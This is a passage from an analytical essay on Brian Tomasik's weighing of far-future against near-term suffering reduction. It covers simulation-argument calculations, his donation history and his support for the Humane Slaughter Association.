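This derivation treats you as one observer who might be anywhere. Tomasik prefers to treat you as all your copies at once, and he gets the same formula. His small example has one real Earth and three simulated ones, and N is 6.5 times E. As a single observer, you have a one-in-four chance of being real, so far-future work is worth a quarter of 6.5 × E × T × D, and short-term work is worth E. As all four copies, you are certain to affect the real future, so far-future work is worth the full 6.5 × E × T × D, but short-term work has its effect four times and is worth 4 × E.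 Both methods give a ratio of about 1.6 × T × D. He finds that the formula still holds if simulated people think slightly differently from real ones and you can't tell which you are.

The two methods agree for any given F, but they can give different answers when F is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody ever runs these simulations and a 99% chance that F is one in a million. Let E/N be 10^-30 and T × D be 10. If you reason as a single observer, you have a 1% chance of being in a world where far-future work is 10^31 times better, so it is 10^29 times better overall. This is Vallinder's objection again. But if you count copies, the simulations contain 10^24 times as much near-term experience as the real planets do. Short-term help is worth that much more if the simulations exist, so far-future work stays about 10^7 times better overall.

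Tomasik accepts that the single observer's reply might work for someone who identifies with only one copy. So his argument depends on treating your copies' choices as your own, unless you accept a disputed rule that counts your existence as evidence that there are many observers like you. Kaas had already warned that if you are unsure how to reason about observers, and treat that uncertainty as an ordinary probability, the mugger's huge numbers come back.

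### What the numbers say

Tomasik sets D at 10^-3. He might be 75% confident that some action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, with a 25% chance that it will increase them, a margin of 50 percentage points. On many far-future questions he is closer to 53% confident, a margin of 6 points, so he discounts by a factor of about ten. He then divides by another hundred because later generations may undo our work, and because an advanced AI may not inherit our values or keep them for millions of years.

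Tomasik sets T at 10^4, supposing that 0.01% of future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ordinary experience on Earth. Without that intense portion, T could be close to 1.

F is harder to guess, and Tomasik says it could be anywhere from nearly 100% to below 10^-15. He assigns 10^-4 to ancestor simulations of every kind, which could come from a 0.05% chance that future civilizations spend 20% of their experience on them. If 1% of those simulations cover the period just before space colonization, F is 10^-6.

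The first row below uses his inputs, and all five rows take E/N as 10^-30.

| Case | T | D | F | Far-future value ÷ short-term value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tomasik's estimates | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^7 |
| No such simulations | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 0 | 10^31 |
| Nothing but such simulations | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 1 | 10 |
| An earlier sketch by Tomasik, roughly translated | 10^2 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 1 |
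| Future minds no more intense than ours | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 0.1 |

Tomasik's own estimates still favor the far future by ten million to one. He thinks it will probably stay ahead after more analysis, but he doesn't trust his inputs enough to consider the question settled. He means each input to be closer to an average than to a median, because extreme possibilities can dominate an average. A proper calculation would use a range of values for each input.

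As the third row shows, more simulations can't push the ratio below about 10 with Tomasik's T and D, because F is a share and can't exceed 1. Ignoring the tiny E/N, short-term work wins only if T × D is smaller than F. It wins by ten to one in the last row, which assumes that future minds feel no more than we do and that 1% of all future experience belongs to simulated planets like ours. I find neither assumption absurd, but they favor short-term work much more than the ones Tomasik chose.

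### Could F be almost zero?

People today run far more video games than careful reconstructions of history, and our descendants may do the same. Greene notes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that, on a conservative estimate, one computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second. A civilization with such computers could run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations, but it could also run all the ones it wanted on a tiny share of its computers, which would make F tiny.

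Tomasik replies that nobody should be confident that F is so small. Out of roughly ten billion people alive now, probably at least one would want accurate ancestor simulations for their own sake. He guesses that F is unlikely to be below 10^-15 or 10^-20 if a similar fraction of civilizations wants them. His argument also needs only a modest chance of a larger F. With a 1% chance that F is one in a million, the far future's lead grows from 10^7 to about 10^9, and with a 0.01% chance it grows to about 10^11. But if F were 10^-20, the lead would be 10^21, and a far-future fanatic would have little reason to change priorities.

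Simulations would also be rare if almost every civilization died out before colonizing space. In that case N would be small as well, and there would be much less future to improve.

Seeing simulations could weaken the argument. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Teruji Thomas describes a hypothetical person who finds a laboratory running billions of them. Most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own, so if the laboratory is really running them, the discovery could make it less likely that the person is in one.

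### Long simulations and duplicate minds

If simulations ran for billions of years, our copies inside them would have far futures too. Tomasik imagines a real universe containing two simulations, each lasting a fifth as long as the universe itself. If the period before space colonization makes up only 10^-20 of the experience in these simulations, F is at most about 10^-20, so this is another form of the worry that F is tiny. He doubts that most simulations run that long, because most computer processes and companies are short-lived, though a few last a long time, and because errors would pull a simulation further from real history the longer it ran.

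He also points out that a civilization can't simulate more experience than its computers can produce, so the simulated far futures we control are probably smaller than the real ones. But he concedes that this limit applies to simulated short-term futures too. In his framework, far-future work would clearly be better if it were as reliable as short-term work. Even though simulations remove the far future's advantage in size, short-term work is better only if D is small.

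Vallinder suggested that simulated people might also affect the real world if the simulators are studying how civilizations survive. Tomasik thinks a superintelligent AI would have better ways to learn than watching humans do research. Even if it did watch, one simulation among thousands would matter about as much as one response to a large survey.

Some people think that a thousand identical minds matter little more than one. On that view, helping the same animal in a thousand simulations does about a thousandth as much good as Tomasik supposes. Far-future work would also do less good if future minds were duplicates, but those minds may be more varied, so the view probably favors far-future work. Tomasik finds it wrong to discount copies and borrows an argument from Bostrom. An infinite universe probably already contains every possible brain state, so if duplicates didn't count, nothing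 we did could cause or prevent any pain. He adds that most simulations would differ in small details, even if the people in them made the same choices.

### Are the insects there?

Replacing grass lawns with gravel to reduce insect suffering does no good in a simulation that leaves out the insects. Simulating one person, or a few people in a room, would take far less computing power than simulating a planet with all its animals, so there could be many more of these small simulations. Tomasik's F excludes them. He guesses that simulations without detailed animals might be 5 or 20 times as common as those with them, which wouldn't change much, but he admits it's very hard to say.

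Tomasik even wonders whether monitoring wildlife could be harmful, because it might lead the simulators to model in detail animals that they would otherwise have modeled only roughly. In his example, there is a 50% chance that the animals are already modeled in detail, in which case monitoring helps people cut the animals' suffering by 10%. There is also a 5% chance that monitoring causes them to be modeled in detail, which would create 90% of the usual suffering where there was almost none. The expected benefit is 5% of the usual suffering and the expected harm is 4.5%, so they nearly cancel. He has no idea whether these numbers are reasonable.

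A more serious worry about gravel lawns is that having fewer animals might reduce the computing power needed to simulate our world, so the simulators could run more worlds like it. In Tomasik's extreme example, each simulation has 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience for every human one, and people remove 90% of the animals. If the simulators use all the computing power saved to run more copies of the same world, they can run 9.991 times as many, and total wild-animal experience falls by only about 0.09%.

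He replies that scientists may need only a fixed number of simulations, and that most of the computing may go to soil, water and weather. If living things took up 1% of it, halving them would free only 0.5%. The simulators might also use the freed computing for something with less suffering, though he can't rule out something worse. More humane slaughter avoids most of this problem because it makes deaths less painful without noticeably reducing the computing the world requires. The simulation argument therefore supports the Humane Slaughter Association more firmly than it supports gravel lawns.

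### If physics can suffer

Tomasik assumes that most future suffering will take place in computations. But if fundamental physics contains suffering that matters enormously in total, and a future civilization could change physics permanently, then no number of good deeds repeated across simulations could matter as much as that change, and far-future fanaticism would return. Tomasik concedes this for anyone who cares enough about suffering in physics. However, like the mugger's argument, this one relies on raising the stakes of a possibility for which there is very little evidence.

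### Baumann's nine to one

Tobias Baumann, who wrote the supplement to Tomasik's essay on short-term and far-future work, gives the far future a much smaller lead. He estimates that it contains 92% of expected suffering and accounts for about 90% of the difference that a typical altruistic project makes, a lead of about nine to one.

He agrees that the far future is harder to influence, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, but thinks people overrate how easy it is to help now. Insects and small sea animals may account for most present suffering, and the effects of our actions on them are chaotic. The effects of reducing habitat would be more predictable, but Baumann rules it out for reasons of cooperation, and those reasons would also count against gravel lawns. He is also unsure whether the far future is more neglected, since hardly anyone works on wild-animal suffering either, and later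 generations will have their own chance to work on the far future.

These comparisons explain why his two percentages are so close, but they can't reduce a lead of 10^31 to nine. To do that, he relies on the leverage penalty, which he thinks cancels the astronomical stakes before we consider the evidence. The evidence suggests that we can affect a vast future, but he doesn't know how strong it is, so the 90% is a judgment rather than a calculation. With Tomasik's T and D, no value of F produces a lead as small as nine. To agree with Baumann, Tomasik would have to expect less from far-future work even if every future simulated mind lived on a planet like ours.

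## How did his balance change, and why does he support both?

Even after allowing for simulations, Tomasik roughly estimates that far-future work is ten million times as valuable as near-term work. Yet in 2022 he said he planned to give his own money to charities that work mainly on animal welfare. His beliefs and his giving have changed since he became an altruist in 2000, often at different times and for different reasons.

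### Before and after 2005

Tomasik preferred long-run causes before he knew about astronomical futures. He traces his altruism to a 2000 speech by Ralph Nader, then the Green Party's candidate for US president, who wanted to change whole systems. In 2004 Tomasik wrote a journal entry in favor of long-run altruism called "The Trunk of the Problem". He was then an environmentalist because he thought protecting nature would prevent more human suffering in the long run than helping people directly. He didn't yet think animals could suffer much. In *Why I Support the Humane Slaughter Association*, a 2015 essay, he recalls volunteering around 2002 to kill some of his family's chickens with an axe. It bothered him only slightly, though some birds needed two blows.

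An article by the philosopher Peter Singer changed Tomasik's mind about animals in 2005. Late that year, Tomasik came across the argument about astronomical numbers of future beings. He says he was a relatively simple-minded maximizer of expected value, and he quickly concluded that the far future outweighed everything else. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says he probably held something like far-future fanaticism from about 2006 to 2013.

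In the middle of that period, Tomasik (2009) asked in *Charities*, a thread on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, what various groups could do with an extra $15,000. He soon leaned toward the Singularity Institute. A member, Arepo, replied with a list of discounts on the value of such a gift, including 1/2 in case AI came much later than expected and 1/20 in case the researchers misjudged the main risks. Apart from one about God, the discounts multiply to about one in 29 million. Tomasik agreed with several of them, but answered that even a multiplier of 10^-15 would leave the far future well ahead of a charity that treats blindness.

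He also admitted in the thread that he felt drawn to immediate results, such as sparing chickens pain at slaughter, even when their expected value was lower. He attributed this to being an irrational human and considered splitting his donation. So he already had the later compromise in mind in 2009, but he still saw the wish to help now as a weakness.

### Where the money went

| Years | Main recipient | His reason |
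|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | Vegan Outreach | It seemed to persuade people to go vegetarian very cheaply |
| 2009 | Singularity Institute | It would do research on suffering that it wouldn't otherwise have done |
| 2010–12 | Vegan Outreach | He feared that the institute's work did net harm |
| 2013 | Animal Charity Evaluators | A dollar there seemed to achieve more than a dollar to the charities it recommended |
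| From 2014 | His own foundational research | He no longer knew whether many standard projects did good or harm |

The 2009 gift was earmarked for a particular topic. That December, the blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) told utilitarians that donors of at least $1,000 could discuss a new research topic with the institute, and suggested studying which computations count as suffering. But Tomasik came to worry that the institute's efforts to prevent human extinction might increase suffering. He also wasn't sure that a friendly AI would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer. He went back to Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets promoting vegetarianism, and gave it about $80,000 from 2010 to 2012 with help from Microsoft matching funds.

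His beliefs had hardly changed, although this looks like a move from the far future to the present. In November 2012, he told Wiblin, in *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, that a dollar spent on vegetarian advertising prevented about 120 days of suffering on factory farms and 20 fish deaths. He said wild animals were a much bigger reason to fund it, because he hoped people who came to care about farm animals would later care about suffering in nature. In the years when he was surest about the far future, he gave much more money to vegetarian outreach than to AI research, largely for long-run reasons.

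His doubts grew in 2013, when he began working out how simulations might weaken the case for the far future and noticed that many of the vegetarians he met wanted to preserve wilderness. He remained focused on the far future, though, and said in *Brian Tomasik interviewed by Rhys Southan* (2013) that the best prospects for reducing suffering lay in safety measures and compromises reached before advanced AI and space colonization. The next year he put most of his resources into research on such questions. So he began to work more on the far future while becoming less certain that it outweighed the near term. This makes sense if the main doubt is whether your projects help or harm, because that doubt makes research more valuable.

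### Will others do it anyway?

By 2015 Tomasik had another reason to doubt that far-future work was so much better than work on present suffering. For most causes related to suffering, he kept finding that somebody was already working on them. Until late 2014 he thought that shaping AI might be among the most important things an altruist could do. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* greatly increased interest in the subject, and Elon Musk's $10 million gift followed. Tomasik still thought AI mattered greatly, but he saw much less urgency in adding his own efforts.

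He had a similar experience with digital minds. In 2012 he thought hardly anyone was considering whether future computer programs might suffer, but he then found many papers on the subject. Most discussed programs resembling humans or animals, and few discussed "suffering subroutines", small processes that might count as suffering inside larger systems. He expected others to start considering these subroutines long before they existed in astronomical numbers.

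His expectation has proved partly right. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a research program on the welfare of its own models, but these models are closer to the humanlike minds that people were already discussing than to subroutines.

If others will eventually do the work, an early donation mainly makes it happen sooner. Tomasik concludes that altruists should favor subjects that people won't take up out of curiosity alone, and he names wild-animal suffering, insect suffering and negative utilitarianism. I think he is right about these, but the argument is weaker for AI, because many people in that field want humanity to survive and colonize space, which he fears would multiply suffering. The work he cares about can therefore be short of money even when the field as a whole is well funded.

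### Two utility functions

In his essay on short-term and far-future work, Tomasik says he has at least two utility functions in his brain, or separate standards for ranking outcomes. Under one, he is willing to gamble on the far future to maximize expected value. Under the other, he needs to prevent torture-level suffering in the short run. He gives each a share of his time and money, with at least about 40% for short-term work. He bases that figure on how strongly he feels and offers no calculation for it.

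The usual objection to splitting donations is that it is irrational. If one charity does more good per dollar and your gift is too small to change that, every dollar you give to another charity does less good than it could. Tomasik used to make this objection. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that altruism practiced for its spiritual benefit is selfishness, and that an altruist should "shut up and multiply".

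Tomasik's first reply is that emotions often contain wisdom that explicit reasoning lacks. A crude utilitarian calculation might favor lying and stealing for the greater good, but most people feel uneasy about this, and they are right to, because such behavior usually backfires. Unease is therefore a good reason to distrust a strange calculation. But unease about the far future could also come from scope neglect, which Tomasik calls a bias, so we can't use it to decide how much to give to each side.

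His second reply is that any set of values looks absurd when you push it to its limits, so caring about risk for its own sake is a legitimate moral choice. I find this the strongest of the four. If he has two goals, dividing his money between them is no more irrational than spending on both food and rent. But the reply won't persuade anyone who doesn't care about risk for its own sake. Its strength also depends on what kind of risk he wants to avoid. Relieving some pain now makes it more likely that he will have done some good, but it does little to protect the world against an astronomically bad future.

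He also argues that competition from short-term charities can keep long-term projects from turning into enjoyable philosophy with no clear benefit. That may be true, but he gives no example, and a donor who wanted discipline could ask far-future groups for better evidence.

In his last reply, Tomasik says he can't remain fully empathetic while impartially optimizing an abstract calculation, and he fears that without compassion he might drift toward an aesthetics-based moral view that increased suffering. This is a plausible account of his own psychology, but if it were the only reason for short-term giving, he should give just enough to stay compassionate, which might take much less than 40%.

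Yudkowsky does leave room for feelings, advising people to buy "fuzzies", or warm feelings, separately from "utilons", or units of expected good. Tomasik says his compromise is essentially the same, but I think it goes further, because he gives short-term relief a large and permanent share of his resources, whereas Yudkowsky treats warm feelings as something to buy cheaply. Tomasik is more relaxed about small sums. In *Interview about Ethics and Effective Altruism* (Tomasik and Nam, 2016), he recalls that someone asked him for money while he was handing out Vegan Outreach brochures. He promised to buy the person food and then grudgingly paid for a chicken burrito, planning to offset the harm by handing out a few more brochures.

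Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the far future, challenged a theory that would formalize Tomasik's preference by counting each additional person a little less than the one before. Under that theory, future people would count for less, but so would people and animals alive now, because so many lived before them. Tomasik replies that people devised such theories to fit their intuitions, so a theory that doesn't fit them fails its purpose. He adds that risk aversion describes his feelings better. Shulman also gave a less emotional argument for splitting donations. The Against Malaria Foundation clearly saves lives now and is unlikely to be exceptionally bad for the long run, so it would be a strong addition to a set of donations meant to do well under many worldviews.

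Having two goals lets Tomasik admit that the far-future argument is strong while still helping animals now. He suspects that many people deny the argument because they want to relieve suffering they can see, and he thinks it is often better to change your values than to distort your beliefs. I find this more honest than searching for a flaw in the calculation, but it fits poorly with his first reply, because if unease about a gamble is evidence that something is wrong with it, that unease should change his beliefs as well as his values.

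### Why slaughter and not diet?

In 2009 Tomasik called humane slaughter the low-risk option with low expected value. Yet he estimated that a campaign to extend US slaughter law to chickens would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 painful slaughters per dollar, compared with at most 358 for Vegan Outreach. He still thought Vegan Outreach was better at changing long-run attitudes, and it also spared animals whole lives on factory farms.

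Tomasik became less confident in campaigns against meat. Cattle eat plants that could otherwise feed many smaller animals, so eating less beef might increase the number of wild animals that suffer. He also worried that slogans about liberating animals would teach people to leave nature alone. Humane slaughter avoids much of this uncertainty because it keeps the number of farm animals roughly constant. He joined the Humane Slaughter Association in 2015.

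He also thinks slaughter accounts for at least a third, and perhaps half, of a typical farm animal's suffering. In the main method for slaughtering chickens, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, workers hang the birds upside down by the legs on a line that moves up to 140 birds a minute, and an electrified water bath stuns them. Some birds are still conscious when they reach the scalding tanks, and Tomasik believes their last moments may be worse than everything before.

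His sample estimate for the association uses farmed trout, which often suffocate for several minutes. The association helped develop electrical stunning for fish in Britain.

1. About 50 million rainbow trout come from farms in the European Union each year, and Britain's share by population is 6.4 million.
2. If 20% pass through the stunners, only a quarter of the stunners work properly, and a successful stun makes death half as bad, the benefit equals preventing 160,000 suffocations a year.
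3. Suppose the movement for fish stunning brought the technology forward by 15 years, and the association did nothing else for 15 years but deserves 20% of the credit. Each year of its work then prevents about 30,000 suffocations.
4. The association spends about $500,000 a year. Tomasik triples this to count volunteers and other unpaid effort, and gets $50 per suffocation prevented.

He chose cautious values for most of these inputs. For instance, he assumed that the manufacturer's machines stun 20% of British trout, while the manufacturer says 95%. But fish stunning is one of the association's great successes, and the next donation may achieve less. Tomasik points out that the association had about £3.6 million in investments and had been spending less than it took in, so extra money might not be used for years.

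The case for humane slaughter also depends on how you weigh the intensity of pain against its duration. A stunner can prevent minutes of agony, while better living conditions might prevent months of milder distress. The research group Rethink Priorities notes that nobody has settled which matters more to reduce, and that there is little evidence on how long intense pain lasts when fish die by conventional methods. Tomasik puts great weight on intensity, so humane slaughter looks better to him than it would to many others who care about animals.

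Some of his activist friends worry that humane slaughter makes consumers complacent. He cites a writer who visited a ranch famous for humane beef and saw workers shoot two of 21 cows twice. Three weeks later, the writer ordered the ranch's beef from a menu without hesitation. Tomasik still thinks reforms probably increase concern for animals on balance, but he has little evidence for this.

In the far future, supporters of animal rights would object to using animals to make other planets habitable or to fill detailed simulations of nature, while people concerned only with welfare might allow it if the animals seemed happy enough. The association could therefore help animals now while strengthening ideas that protect them less well in space. Tomasik grants this, but he thinks the animal-rights view may be a worse guide after unexpected discoveries, because its supporters defend the status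 quo instead of weighing how much animals would suffer under each policy.

### What he says now

Tomasik's later statements show little sign that he has rejected the far-future argument. In *Interview with John Lamberton*, written in 2021 and listed on his site under 2022, he considers whether an unimaginably large number of people getting dust specks in their eyes is worse than one person being tortured for 50 years. He feels conflicted, but thinks it safer to say that the specks are worse. Large numbers apparently still influence his judgment, though this example involves no tiny probabilities. He also says that animal advocates pay too little attention to slaughter, and that being "a slave to utility" can be tiring.

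His most direct statement is a June 2022 note, which Grilo (2024) reposted in *Brian Tomasik on charity*. For reducing expected suffering over the long run, Tomasik ranks the Center for Reducing Suffering first and the Center on Long-Term Risk a close second. He thinks both do important work, but the Center for Reducing Suffering needs money more. He advises both organizations.

As of 2022, Tomasik plans to give his personal wealth over time to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare. His favorite is the Humane Slaughter Association. He says far-future work can feel very abstract and that it's hard to know whether it does more good than harm. He wants to avoid feeling that he may have wasted his life on excessive speculation. In 2015 he wanted at least about 40% of his resources to go to short-term work. Under the 2022 plan, most or all of his own money would go to short-term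 work, and he would support far-future work mainly with his time and advice.
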